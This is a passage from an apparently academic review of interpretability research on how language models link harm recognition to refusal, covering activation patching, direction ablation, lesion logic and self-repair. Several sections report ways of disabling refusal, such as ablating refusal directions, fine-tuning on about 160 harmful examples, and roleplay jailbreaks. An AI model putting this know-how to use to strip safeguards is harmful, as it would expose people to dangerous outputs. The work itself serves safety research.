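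Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes perpendicular directions for content and for decisions as "architecturally favored, not a discovered surprise". In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions varied widely with the choice of token. It was 0.16 when the refusal direction came from a later token. When both directions came from the end of the request, it was 0.977 after rescaling each dimension to have the same spread. The rescaled cosine was 0.49 when the refusal direction came from the model's written reasoning.

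The cosine of 0.977 is no better evidence for a single mechanism than 0.16 is for two. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the directions at the end of the request came from overlapping comparisons, since the harmful requests were largely the ones the model refused. Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid this confusion of harm with refusal by using two different tokens, but the difference in position could by itself produce a low cosine.

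A simple control would help separate the effect of token position from the difference between harm and refusal. Researchers could compute a harm direction at each of the two tokens, using harmful and harmless requests that the model treats the same way, and measure the cosine between the two directions. If they are nearly perpendicular, a similarly low cosine between harm and refusal would not be evidence of whether harm and refusal are different properties. If the two harm directions are closely aligned, the low cosine between harm and refusal would be more informative.

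### Perpendicular but not independent

Perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism, even when they are measured at a single token and their angle is compared with a suitable chance baseline. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by their effect on refusal instead of averaging internal states. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions of directions that controlled refusal, which they call concept cones. Each cone has several perpendicular directions at its edges, and every direction between them also affects refusal.

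Two directions can therefore be perpendicular and still control the same behaviour. The perpendicular directions in a cone all control refusal, so a cosine of zero is not enough to establish that two directions have separate functions. Some directions in a cone may represent different reasons for refusing, but we cannot determine this from the angle between them.

Models can have several refusal directions, so comparing a harm direction with only one of them can miss an overlap. Suppose a state consists of three numbers, refusal depends on the second and third, and researchers have found only the direction (0, 1, 0). A harm direction of (0.7, 0, 0.7) would be perpendicular to that direction but would overlap heavily with the part of refusal they had missed. This concern is realistic because *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even sets of five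 directions did not fully capture refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B when the reasons for refusing went beyond safety.

A direction computed from averages may include more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that ablating such a direction lowers a model's score on a test about common falsehoods. Wollschläger and colleagues measured a drop from 61.1 to 52.8 in Gemma 2 9B, but only to 56.7 when they ablated a direction optimized to limit side effects. Both directions controlled refusal, but the averaged one disturbed other abilities more. Its angle to a harm direction would partly reflect whatever else it contained.

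The most important objection is that later layers can connect directions that are perpendicular in an earlier one. Ablating a direction leaves the scores along all perpendicular directions unchanged at that point, but what later layers compute may depend on what the ablation removed. If a later layer raises the refusal score whenever the harm score is high, ablating the harm direction will reduce refusal even if the two directions are exactly perpendicular.

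Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it only if intervening on either one leaves the other unaffected across the model's layers. They report that some refusal directions meet this standard, and conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. This result does not show that any of these mechanisms is independent of harm recognition, because they selected all the directions for their effect on refusal.

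The same standard could test the relationship between harm and refusal. If recognition feeds refusal, ablating the harm direction should lower the refusal score in later layers, but ablating the refusal direction should not change the harm score. If the two run in parallel, neither ablation should affect the other score. Yeo and colleagues found that suppressing harm features roughly halved the activity of refusal features, which is evidence that refusal depends on recognition, if those features really represent harm.

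The choice of token could also bias the second half of this test. An intervention only at the last marker cannot change the harm signal at the end of the request, because the request comes earlier. The signal would therefore stay the same even if recognizing harm and refusing shared a mechanism. To avoid this bias, researchers would have to intervene at the end of the request as well, or measure harm at the marker or later.

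The angle between two directions cannot show which of these relationships holds. Reblitz-Richardson reached a similar conclusion about refusal and moral judgment, and used patching to test which information the refusal decision depends on.

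## Patching experiments on the link between recognition and refusal

Activation patching can test directly whether refusal depends on recognition. If it does, replacing the states that carry recognition in a harmful request with those from a harmless one, or the reverse, should change a later refusal signal.

Lesioning a component, which means setting its output to zero, removes everything in that output. If the model then stops refusing, it may have lost information about harm, but it may also have lost the topic or language of the request. Patching can be more selective, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. To find where a model stores the location of the Colosseum, they suggest copying states from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in". The two prompts share a language and sentence structure, so a change in the answer must come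 from the landmark. Similarly, researchers can patch between two requests that differ only in harmfulness to change the harm information and little else.

The copied state is also one the model has produced, whereas an output of zero may never occur in normal use. Patching is therefore less likely than zeroing to disrupt the model's behavior just by creating unusual internal states. Some risk remains because the copied state is combined with states from a different request.

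### Causing a refusal and breaking one

Copying states from a harmful request into a harmless one tests whether those states are enough to cause a refusal. Copying in the other direction tests whether the model needs them to keep refusing. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different results.

Suppose a model has two harm detectors, one for dangerous words and one for dangerous intentions, and both respond to a harmful request. Researchers patch only one of them:

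| The model refuses if | Harmless state copied into the harmful request | Harmful state copied into the harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector responds | Still refuses | Refuses |
| Both detectors respond | Stops refusing | Still answers |

If either of two detectors is enough to trigger refusal, patching one to stop refusal won't reveal its role, because the other still triggers it. If refusal requires both detectors, patching one to cause refusal won't reveal its role either, because the other is still inactive.

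Where researchers patch also matters, because a state late in the model already reflects earlier computation. Copying the whole state at the last marker before the answer would probably transfer the refusal, but this would show only that the decision had been made by then. To test the link, researchers have to patch an earlier state that carries recognition and measure the effect on refusal later in the model.

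### From harm detection heads to refusal heads

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) ran such a test on six chat models in *From Detection to Refusal*. They wrote pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that differed by a single word. They classified attention heads as detection heads if the last token of the request attended more to the harmful word than to its replacement. They classified as refusal heads those whose output during the answer pointed most strongly along a refusal direction.

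The researchers then swapped only the detection heads' output between the two requests in each pair. They measured how much of the gap in the refusal heads' activity this swap accounted for:

| Model | Harmless output copied into the harmful request | Harmful output copied into the harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
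| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

In five of the six models, the refusal heads followed the detection heads in both directions. This is hard to explain if recognition and refusal run on parallel routes. An earlier component driving both sets of heads can't explain it either, because the swap left everything before the detection heads unchanged.

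In every model, adding the harmful output had a larger effect than removing it. We would expect this if refusal can draw on several sources of harm information. The difference could also come from backup components, which sometimes partly take over when researchers disrupt the usual ones.

The experiment doesn't establish that the "detection" heads detect harm. Chu and colleagues chose these heads for their attention to the word that differed, so the heads may only pass on which word it was, with later layers determining whether it is dangerous. They also measured the activity of refusal heads, not whether the model refused. The experiment does show that information about the harmful word reaches the refusal mechanism through these heads, which is a large part of what the everyday account of refusal requires.

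Llama 3 is the exception, and Chu and colleagues suggest that its route from detection to refusal may be more diffuse or may partly bypass these heads. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar imbalance in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 16, patching in harmful content raised the refusal signal by 0.142, but removing it lowered the signal by only 0.014, which could be chance. Removing harmful content at earlier layers had a consistent effect. Llama 3.1 may therefore determine its refusal before layer 16, so that removing the harm information there is too late to have much effect.

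### How patching part of a state can mislead

Chu and colleagues copied the full output of their chosen heads. Researchers often copy only the part of a state that lies along one or a few directions, to find out which information in the state matters. But this can create a state that no request would produce.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can switch on a dormant route, one that could change the output but normally stays inactive. Their small example also works for refusal. Suppose that a state has three numbers and that

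refusal score = 2 × (second number) + (third number).

A harmful request gives (4, 0, 4) and a harmless one gives (0, 0, 0), so their scores are 4 and 0. The first number has no effect on the model's output. The second could strongly affect refusal but is always zero, so only the third normally causes refusal.

Now researchers patch the harmful request into the harmless one along the direction (1, 1, 0), which treats the first two numbers as a unit. The first number is 4 higher in the harmful request and the second is the same in both, so the patch raises each by the average difference, 2. The harmless request's state becomes (2, 2, 0) and its score becomes 4, the same as the harmful request's. The patch produced this score by combining the first number, which the model ignores, with the second, which never varies, while the third number, the one that matters, stayed at zero. The matching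 score makes it seem that the patch found the model's harm signal when it did not.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling this an illusion. The test that Makelov and colleagues used removes the part of a direction that the output ignores and checks whether the effect survives. When Wu and colleagues applied it to the third number, which carries the signal, only 20% of the effect survived, so the test can reject a correct answer. They regard dormant routes as facts about a network's geometry that researchers should want to discover.

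Whether to call a dormant route an illusion depends partly on what researchers want to know. Finding the route is a discovery about what a network could be made to do, but whatever the route is called, the patch leads to the wrong conclusion about what normally makes a model refuse.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose measuring the problem by comparing the effect of patching along a direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no choice of direction. In the three-number example, copying the whole state gives a score of 4. A search for the direction with the largest effect would find one that gives about 8.3. The rest of the state would contribute about −4.3, because in this simple case the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole.

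Real networks follow this rule only approximately, but they show the same excess. On one benchmark, directions trained to change the output had a median effect two to three times that of the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the whole state's effect instead of producing the largest possible one, changing nothing else, most of the excess disappeared.

Most harm and refusal directions are differences of means, not directions trained to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that patching along a difference of means should produce no excess, to a first approximation, if every pair changes the state along the same line and the type of request determines the expected answer. The concern is greater for directions selected for their effect on refusal, such as those of Wollschläger and colleagues. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching in base models, not steering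 or ablation in chat models.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that even patching along a single difference-of-means direction moves states away from those the network naturally produces. Makelov and colleagues think patches to the residual stream are less likely to activate dormant routes than patches inside a feed-forward block, but they could still activate them.

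### What refusal draws on in OLMo 3

The earlier comparison of refusal with moral judgment in OLMo 3 used patches along 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson also tested different numbers of directions, ranking them by how much of the variation between moral and neutral texts each captured and patching along the top 1, 3, 8 and 16.

The measure was transfer, the share of the full patch's effect that the restricted patch reproduces. In the original run of 23 pairs, for example, the full patch changed the refusal signal by −0.0833, and a patch restricted to three moral directions changed it by −0.0282. The transfer was therefore 0.0282 / 0.0833, or 0.34. That patch used a separately constructed set of three directions. For the ranked directions, the results with all 42 pairs were:

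| Directions patched | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

As more directions were patched, transfer to moral judgment kept rising, while transfer to refusal levelled off after three. Random directions transferred almost nothing. Transfer to refusal levelled off in both the original 23 pairs and the 19 added later. The judgment figures came from pairs common to both runs, so the replication tested only the refusal curve.

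The gap between the curves is less certain than it appears in the table. Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the gap at each step. The only interval for the difference between judgment and refusal comes from the separate three-direction patch, and it runs from −0.07 to 0.39 around an estimate of 0.21. It includes zero, so refusal and moral judgment may depend equally on these directions. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to determine whether they do.

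Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo 3 draws on harm rather than on moral content more broadly, because the single harm direction accounted for at least as much of the effect on refusal (0.33) as all 16 moral directions. But about two-thirds of the effect came from something the harm direction did not capture. This could be further information about harm, or topic and wording, which also differ somewhat within the pairs.

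This experiment measured two outcomes, both of them internal signals. OLMo 3 refused at most about 17% of requests at any level on a scale of increasingly harmful intentions, so it is unclear how often the measured shifts would have changed its answer.

An ablation in the same model suggests that refusal may not be independent of moral judgment. OLMo 3 originally refused 62 of 100 harmful requests. After Reblitz-Richardson removed a direction for moral judgment at one layer, it refused 74, whereas removing random directions left the number at 62. The ablation may have removed moral content that normally reduces refusal, or it may have affected a nearby part of the refusal mechanism. Removing the refusal direction at that layer made the model refuse 33 requests it had answered and answer 17 it had refused. In the earlier experiment, OLMo 3 stopped refusing altogether after the refusal direction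 was removed throughout the model's weights.

The experiment is most useful as evidence that harm recognition and refusal are linked. The harm patch suggests that refusal in OLMo 3 partly depends on harm information. Even a clear gap between the two curves would not show that refusal is separate from harm recognition, because the experiment compares refusal with moral judgment, which is broader.

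### A harm signal that has to be repeated

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* examines Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The link between recognizing harm and refusing seems to work in English but often fail in other languages, where the model answers some requests that it refuses in English.

The model represents harm similarly in all six languages tested. At layer 11, the harm directions for different Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction, far above chance. The internal change that accompanies refusal comes later and is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, but that alone is little evidence of whether one causes the other.

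The researchers added the harm direction once, at layer 10, and used the model's state at that layer and later ones to estimate how likely it was to produce a refusal word next. The addition raised the estimated log-probability of a refusal word by 1.70 at layer 10, 1.62 at layer 12 and 0.62 at layer 14. At the output, the refusal word was slightly less likely than without the addition.

They then added the direction at every token the model generated. This restored refusal for 65% of the harmful requests that the model had previously answered in Indian languages (95% interval 50% to 78%), compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. It made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests. The effect was strongest when they added the direction between layers 5 and 10 and much weaker from layer 12 onwards.

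The researchers conclude that refusal develops during generation and not in a single pass through the model. However, the two experiments are hard to compare directly because they measured different things. After a single addition, the researchers looked at the next word, but a model that reasons first is unlikely to begin with a refusal word. Even without steering, the log-probability of a refusal word at the output was about −38, which makes it practically impossible. They did not report whether a single addition led to a refusal hundreds of words later.

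Repeated steering could also work through the model's written reasoning. A stronger harm signal may lead the model to write that the request is dangerous, and it may then refuse because it has read that statement. Recognition would still cause refusal, but partly through the written reasoning. The second model in the study does not write out its reasoning, so experiments on it could not test this part of the account.

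### Disconnection

When a model recognizes harm but answers anyway, its refusal mechanism may be broken, or recognition and refusal may both work but the connection between them may be damaged. Neurologists have long known of similar cases in people, called disconnection syndromes, in which an injury damages the connection between two parts of the brain that still work.

Patients whose brain hemispheres no longer communicate are the best-known case of a lost connection between two intact abilities. When a blindfolded patient holds a familiar object in the left hand, the right hemisphere receives the information. The patient can then pick out the same object by touch with that hand, but usually can't name it, because speech depends mainly on the left hemisphere. The patient can still recognize the object and can still speak, but has lost the connection that lets recognition lead to speech.

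The same failure is possible in any system where recognition feeds refusal. Damage to the link would differ from the two kinds of damage considered earlier:

| Damage | Judging harm | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing on other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer | Lost | Lost | Spared |
| Link | Spared | Lost | Spared |
| Refuser | Spared | Lost | Lost |

If researchers test only harmful requests, they can't distinguish damage to the link between recognition and refusal from damage to the refusal mechanism. They can do so by also testing requests that the model normally declines for other reasons, such as making a phone call. The model should still decline these if only the link is broken, but not if the refusal mechanism is.

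The two faults also respond differently to a higher harm score. Suppose a model refuses when the refuser receives a signal above 1, and a dangerous request has a harm score of 2. If the link passes on only 40% of the score, the refuser receives 0.8 and the model answers. Doubling the harm score to 4 raises the signal to 1.6, and the model refuses. If the link is completely cut, no increase in the harm score will make the model refuse.

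In Sarvam-30B, the link between recognizing harm and refusing seems weakened rather than severed, because a stronger harm signal often restored refusal. The refusal mechanism itself probably still works, since the stronger signal could trigger it and the model can refuse in English. The parts of the model most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages at layer 11 (0.43, where 1 is complete overlap) but hardly at all at layer 18 (0.03). The shared harm signal may therefore reach refusal by a different route in each language.

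Weaker recognition may also account for some of the missing refusals, since the difference between harmful and harmless states was larger in English (37.4) than in any Indian language (22 to 25). Another possibility is that something suppresses refusal. Halving the output of the attention heads in the last layer restored refusal in 54% of the tested cases, with little damage to the model's fluency. If so, recognition, refusal and the link between them could all be intact.

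Other models show similar failures between the request and the answer. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) study cases where models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. They report that the internal distinction between harmful and harmless can remain strong at the request but weaken where the answer begins, and that reversing selected internal changes restores refusal. This also looks more like a weakened link between recognition and refusal than a broken refusal mechanism.

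Some cases don't clearly fit either a broken link between recognition and refusal or a broken refusal mechanism. In Zhao and colleagues' study, models that learned to accept harmful requests kept both their harm signal and their refusal signal, so the change probably affected a step after the refusal signal. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma, it lost most of its safety-related refusals and more than half of the others. Breaking only the link should have left the other refusals intact, while breaking the refusal mechanism should have ended nearly all of them, so the removal may have partly damaged both.

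Late recognition of harm can also look like a disconnection between recognition and refusal. *HARC* finds that models often register harm while writing a harmful answer, even when they showed little sign of it at the end of the request. Researchers who measured recognition only during the answer would wrongly conclude that the model had recognized the harm in time but failed to act on it. A test for disconnection therefore has to measure recognition before the answer begins.

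The link between recognition and refusal would be difficult to cut because it probably runs through many components. Reblitz-Richardson traced how the refusal signal reaches the last marker before the answer in OLMo 3. The ten most important attention heads accounted for 45% of the heads' specific contribution, and it took 67 heads to account for 80%. Feed-forward blocks supplied 38% of the whole signal. None of the ten heads carried mainly harm information. Removing so many components would probably damage much else in the model, so patching may be a better way to block harm information while leaving other reasons for refusal in place.

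A confirmed disconnection between recognition and refusal would be good evidence that they are separate mechanisms, since each would have to work without the link. But it would show only a one-way dissociation, in which the model can still judge harm but doesn't refuse harmful requests.

### Training recognition and refusal to activate together

If the link between recognition and refusal is weak, training might strengthen it. *HARC* fine-tunes models so that their harm and refusal directions become active together on harmful requests. Let h be the cosine between the model's state at the last token of the request and the harm direction, and let r be the cosine between its state at the marker before the answer and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, training reduces the penalty

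max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r),

where m is a target value. For a harmless request, training penalizes positive values of h and r. The method applies similar penalties while the model writes its answer, and it also trains the model to produce refusals and to keep its usual behaviour on harmless requests.

After this training, the two directions were more closely aligned in the trained layers and in later ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average rate of harmful answers across four tests fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, while refusals of safe prompts in XSTest fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. In Qwen2.5 7B, harmful answers fell from 63.2% to 13.3% and refusals of safe prompts from 9.1% to 2.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples made Llama refuse 23.9% of the safe prompts. That comparison does not isolate the effect of coupling, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the penalty for changing the model's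 behaviour on harmless requests.

The result shows only that recognition and refusal did not always activate together before training. They need not have been separate mechanisms that training joined. A single mechanism with a high threshold for refusal could have behaved the same way, and training could have lowered the threshold.

The penalty also doesn't require refusal to depend on recognition. Suppose m is 0.5. A harmful request that the model recognizes might have h = 0.6 and r = 0.1, which gives a penalty of 0 + 0.4. One that it fails to recognize might have h = 0.1 and r = 0.1, which gives 0.4 + 0.4. The term that pushes refusal up is 0.4 in both cases. Training could reduce the penalty by strengthening the link between recognition and refusal, or by improving two parallel routes that respond to the same requests.

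Some results favour a link between recognition and refusal. The method helped least with harmful requests that the model represented much like harmless ones, and according to the paper, it amplifies an existing harm signal but cannot create one. However, parallel routes to recognition and refusal could also fail on the same requests if both relied on similar features of the text. Further training on only about 160 harmful examples undid the change.

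Patching could test whether training strengthened the link between recognizing harm and refusing, or only taught the model to do both on the same requests. Researchers would copy the harm signal from harmful requests into the model's processing of harmless ones, before and after the training, and measure how often it refused. If the training had strengthened the link, the same harm signal should cause more refusals afterwards. Otherwise, the patch should have about as much effect as before.

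## How damage to one system can look like damage to two

A lesion can ruin one ability and spare another even when both depend on the same part of a model, and a second lesion to that part can spare the first ability and ruin the other. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is therefore weak evidence that harm recognition and refusal are separate until researchers have checked whether different amounts of damage to a single system would produce the same scores.

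### Resources and performance curves

Tim Shallice analysed this problem in 1988, and Davies sets out the argument. In Shallice's simplest case, a patient can read common words but not rare ones, simply because rare words are harder to read.

Davies treats a system's remaining capacity as a resource. When damage reduces this resource, performance on a task either falls or stays the same. A performance/resource curve plots performance against the remaining resource. Two tasks that use the same system can have curves with very different shapes. A dissociation that can be explained by these shapes alone is a resource artifact.

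Suppose that a model uses one safety system both to judge harm and to refuse. Harm judgment withstands mild damage but collapses when the resource runs low, while refusal declines steadily. On a scale from 0 (no ability) to 1 (the undamaged model's level), the scores are:

| Resource left | Harm judgment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.30 |

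The mildly damaged copy is much better at judging harm than at refusing, and the severely damaged copy is better at refusing than at judging harm. If researchers compared only the two scores within each copy, they would see a double dissociation, even though they had damaged the same system in both.

The artifact becomes clear when we compare the copies with each other on one task at a time. The mildly damaged copy does better both at judging harm (0.95 to 0.10) and at refusing (0.60 to 0.30), so there is no crossover. A single resource can never produce a crossover, because a copy that does better at judging harm must have more of the resource left, and so can't do worse at refusing.

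Labelling scores as spared or impaired doesn't make this comparison unnecessary. Suppose researchers count 90 or more correct responses out of 100 as spared:

| | Requests judged correctly | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 99 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Another copy | 70 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

Under this cut-off, the first copy has lost only refusal and the second has lost only judgment. The gap between the two scores within each copy is too large to be due to chance. But the copies differ by only two refusals, which chance could easily explain. They may have the same true refusal rate, as they would if the extra damage that impaired judgment in the second copy left refusal unchanged. Davies warns that a double dissociation can meet the usual definition and still lack a reliable crossover.

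### A crossover without a dedicated part

A crossover means that the tasks depend on more than one resource, but those resources can belong to a single system. Glymour's imaginary system for naming ovals and rectangles used the same two modules for both tasks, but each task relied more on a different module.

In a language model, one component might interpret the request while another carries the result to the point where the answer begins. Suppose that judging harm and refusing both need both components, but that poor interpretation mainly affects judgment and a weak signal at the end mainly affects refusal:

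| Damage | Harm judgment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half of the interpreting component | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Half of the carrying component | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All of either component | 0 | 0 |

The two partly damaged copies form a true crossover, and a large one, although neither component is dedicated to recognizing harm or to refusing.

The last row suggests that completely removing a component can test whether the two abilities are separate. If each ability had its own component, removing one component should leave the other ability intact. Here, completely removing either component ends both abilities.

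Khindkar and Povarova's lesions in Gemma were partial, since the model still refused some requests of each kind after they removed the matching features. The crossover they found rules out a single shared resource, but two shared components could have produced it if the two kinds of request relied on each component to very different degrees.

The crossover test also assumes that damage never improves performance, but in language models it sometimes does. For example, OLMo 3 refused more harmful requests after Reblitz-Richardson removed a direction for moral judgment. A poor scoring method can also make damage look like improvement. If researchers count gibberish as refusal, a mildly damaged copy of a model could score higher at judging harm and a severely damaged copy higher at "refusing", creating a false crossover even though both tasks depend on a single resource.

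### Ceilings and thresholds

Weakening a model's harm signal can affect a probe's score and the model's refusal rate very differently. In an undamaged model, a harm probe often scores close to the maximum, so the signal it reads can weaken considerably before the score drops. But if the model refuses only when that signal exceeds a threshold, a moderate loss can end most refusals.

Suppose that one harm signal both feeds the probe and causes refusals. It averages 6 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, varies around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and triggers a refusal when it exceeds 4. The table compares the intact model with two lesions to this signal:

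| Condition | Average signal, harmful | Average signal, harmless | Probe AUROC | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 98% | 0% |
| Signal weakened | 3 | 0 | 0.98 | 16% | 0% |
| Signal always high | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 98% | 98% |

A lesion that halves the harm signal barely affects the probe but ends most refusals. This looks like intact recognition with broken refusal, even though the rule for refusing is unchanged. When a lesion instead keeps the signal high, the probe can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model refuses as many harmful requests as before. This looks like broken recognition with intact refusal, unless the model is also tested on harmless requests, which it now refuses too.

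A probe's score is therefore not enough to show that recognition has survived a lesion. Researchers should also report how far apart the model's internal states are for harmful and harmless requests. A probe that scores near the maximum might miss a change in this distance as large as the difference between English and the Indian languages in Sarvam-30B.

### Lesions of unequal size

Two lesions can also produce different patterns of symptoms because one does more damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) studied five models of about a billion parameters each, using methods adapted from research on aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. Each lesion set 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights to zero in one matrix of one layer, in either the attention heads or the feed-forward block. Another language model then checked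 the models' answers for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning and repetition.

Feed-forward lesions produced vague, formulaic and off-topic answers more often than attention lesions of the same nominal severity. Across all symptoms, the two average profiles were 3.73 percentage points apart, about the same as the typical change from one severity level to the next (3.68 points). A difference in the amount of damage could therefore produce a gap of this size by itself.

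The feed-forward and attention lesions did different amounts of damage. Across the first 13 layers of Gemma 3 1B, one type of feed-forward matrix has 103.5 million weights in total and one type of attention matrix has 3.8 million, so a "100%" lesion removes 27 times as many weights when it targets the feed-forward matrix. Feed-forward lesions also shifted the model's internal states further than lesions to the attention matrix did. The peak shift was about twice as large in Gemma and about ten times as large in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model.

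Coarse probe results changed by less than 2% after either kind of lesion. Roll and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the lesions did not erase the information the probes read. But it also shows that such probes can miss large differences in how much a lesion disturbs a model. If researchers measured harm recognition with a coarse probe and refusal by the model's behaviour, a large lesion could seem to damage only refusal when it had disrupted both.

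Removing equal numbers of weights doesn't guarantee equal damage. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) identified parameters that mattered across English, Chinese and French, and others that mattered mainly for one language. They then zeroed the most important 1% of each set. Damage to the shared set raised Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, which is worse than choosing tokens at random. Damage to the language-specific sets had milder and more selective effects.

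### Self-repair after a lesion

Even when researchers know exactly what they removed, the rest of the model may behave differently afterward. This could undermine subtractivity, the assumption that damage removes parts without adding to or reorganizing the rest.

Ablation meets this assumption better than brain injury does in one respect, because the remaining weights stay unchanged and the model, unlike KF, has no time to relearn. But training a model to stop refusing can change weights throughout the model and build new mechanisms, so its results may not show what a lesion would do.

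However, parts of a model that stay the same can produce different outputs when their inputs change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the token the model had originally favoured. After some ablations, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Some feed-forward blocks that normally reduced the token's score also reduced it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these responses together offset about 70% of the lost contribution.

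A small effect from an ablation is weak evidence that the removed part was unimportant. The intact model may have relied heavily on a suspected harm detector even if ablating it barely affects refusal.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such self-repair in several model families when they removed single attention heads while the models processed ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model predicted the next token better than before the head was removed.

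Part of this repair comes from rescaling. Before choosing a token, a transformer divides its residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Suppose one head contributes 2 to the correct token's score, everything else contributes 8, and the size is 10. The score is then 10/10 = 1. Removing the head would lower it to 8/10 = 0.80 if the size stayed the same, but the removal can also shrink the stream. If the size falls to 9, the score is 8/9, or about 0.89. Rescaling has then recovered nearly half of the drop, without any later head or feed-forward block compensating. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

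### Backups and counterweights

Researchers disagree about what causes the rest of the repair. The model may have backups that become active only when the main component fails, or it may have components that normally oppose the main one and stop when it is gone. Suppose one component adds 10 to an answer's score and a later one responds by subtracting 7. Removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. The model appears to have repaired most of the damage, even though no other component has taken over the missing one's job.

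Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the first possibility in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads normally help supply "Mary". Removing all three reduced its lead over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

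Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers only examine components one at a time in the intact model. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each component both with the main heads in place and without them. A backup matters much more when the main heads are missing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like self-repair comes from opposition that already exists in the intact model. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the judgment, and they weakened or reversed those neurons' signal by varying amounts. The contributions of later components changed steadily with the size of the intervention. If these components were backups that switched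 on after a failure, their contributions should have stayed level until the signal was weak enough and then risen. Of the 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 reliably showed this steady change, and 52 of those opposed the neurons' signal.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the task with names. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed the same rule and were counterweights. At least some apparent backups were therefore already active. The other three did not follow the rule, so true backups may also exist. The evidence for counterweights comes from narrow tasks with one-word answers, and refusals could work differently.

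Either form of repair could mislead a study of harm recognition. Suppose a model scores 1.0 on both judging harm and refusing, and its main harm detector supplies 0.8 of each score. When the detector is lesioned, other components restore 70% of the lost refusal score but none of the lost judgment score. The judgment score falls to 0.20, but the refusal score falls only to 0.76. This looks like copy A, the damaged model that refuses without recognizing harm. Researchers would take it as evidence of parallel routes, although both abilities depended mainly on the same detector in the intact model.

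### What an ablation puts in place of the missing part

An ablation can't leave a gap, because later layers need a number to work with. Researchers usually replace a component's output with zero, with its average value or with its value on another input. Ahmad and colleagues treat each of these as a dose, which they measure for a pair of inputs that differ only in the property of interest:

dose = (replacement value − midpoint of the pair) ÷ half the difference between the pair

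Suppose that a neuron's value is 6 for a harmful request and 2 for a matching harmless one. The dose is how far the value is above or below the midpoint, 4, divided by half the difference, 2. Leaving the value at 6 is a dose of +1, replacing it with 2 is −1, and replacing it with 4 is 0, which removes the distinction between the two requests. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, twice as far from the midpoint as the harmless request's value. If the model then stops refusing, the cause may be an unusually strong sign of harmlessness rather than the absence of a sign of harm.

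The dose also varies between requests. If another pair has the values 5 and 3, zeroing the neuron is a dose of −4. Replacing the neuron's value with its average is closer to neutral overall, but it can still be a large dose for individual pairs. Two lesions that look equally complete can therefore differ in strength, and one lesion can affect some requests much more than others.

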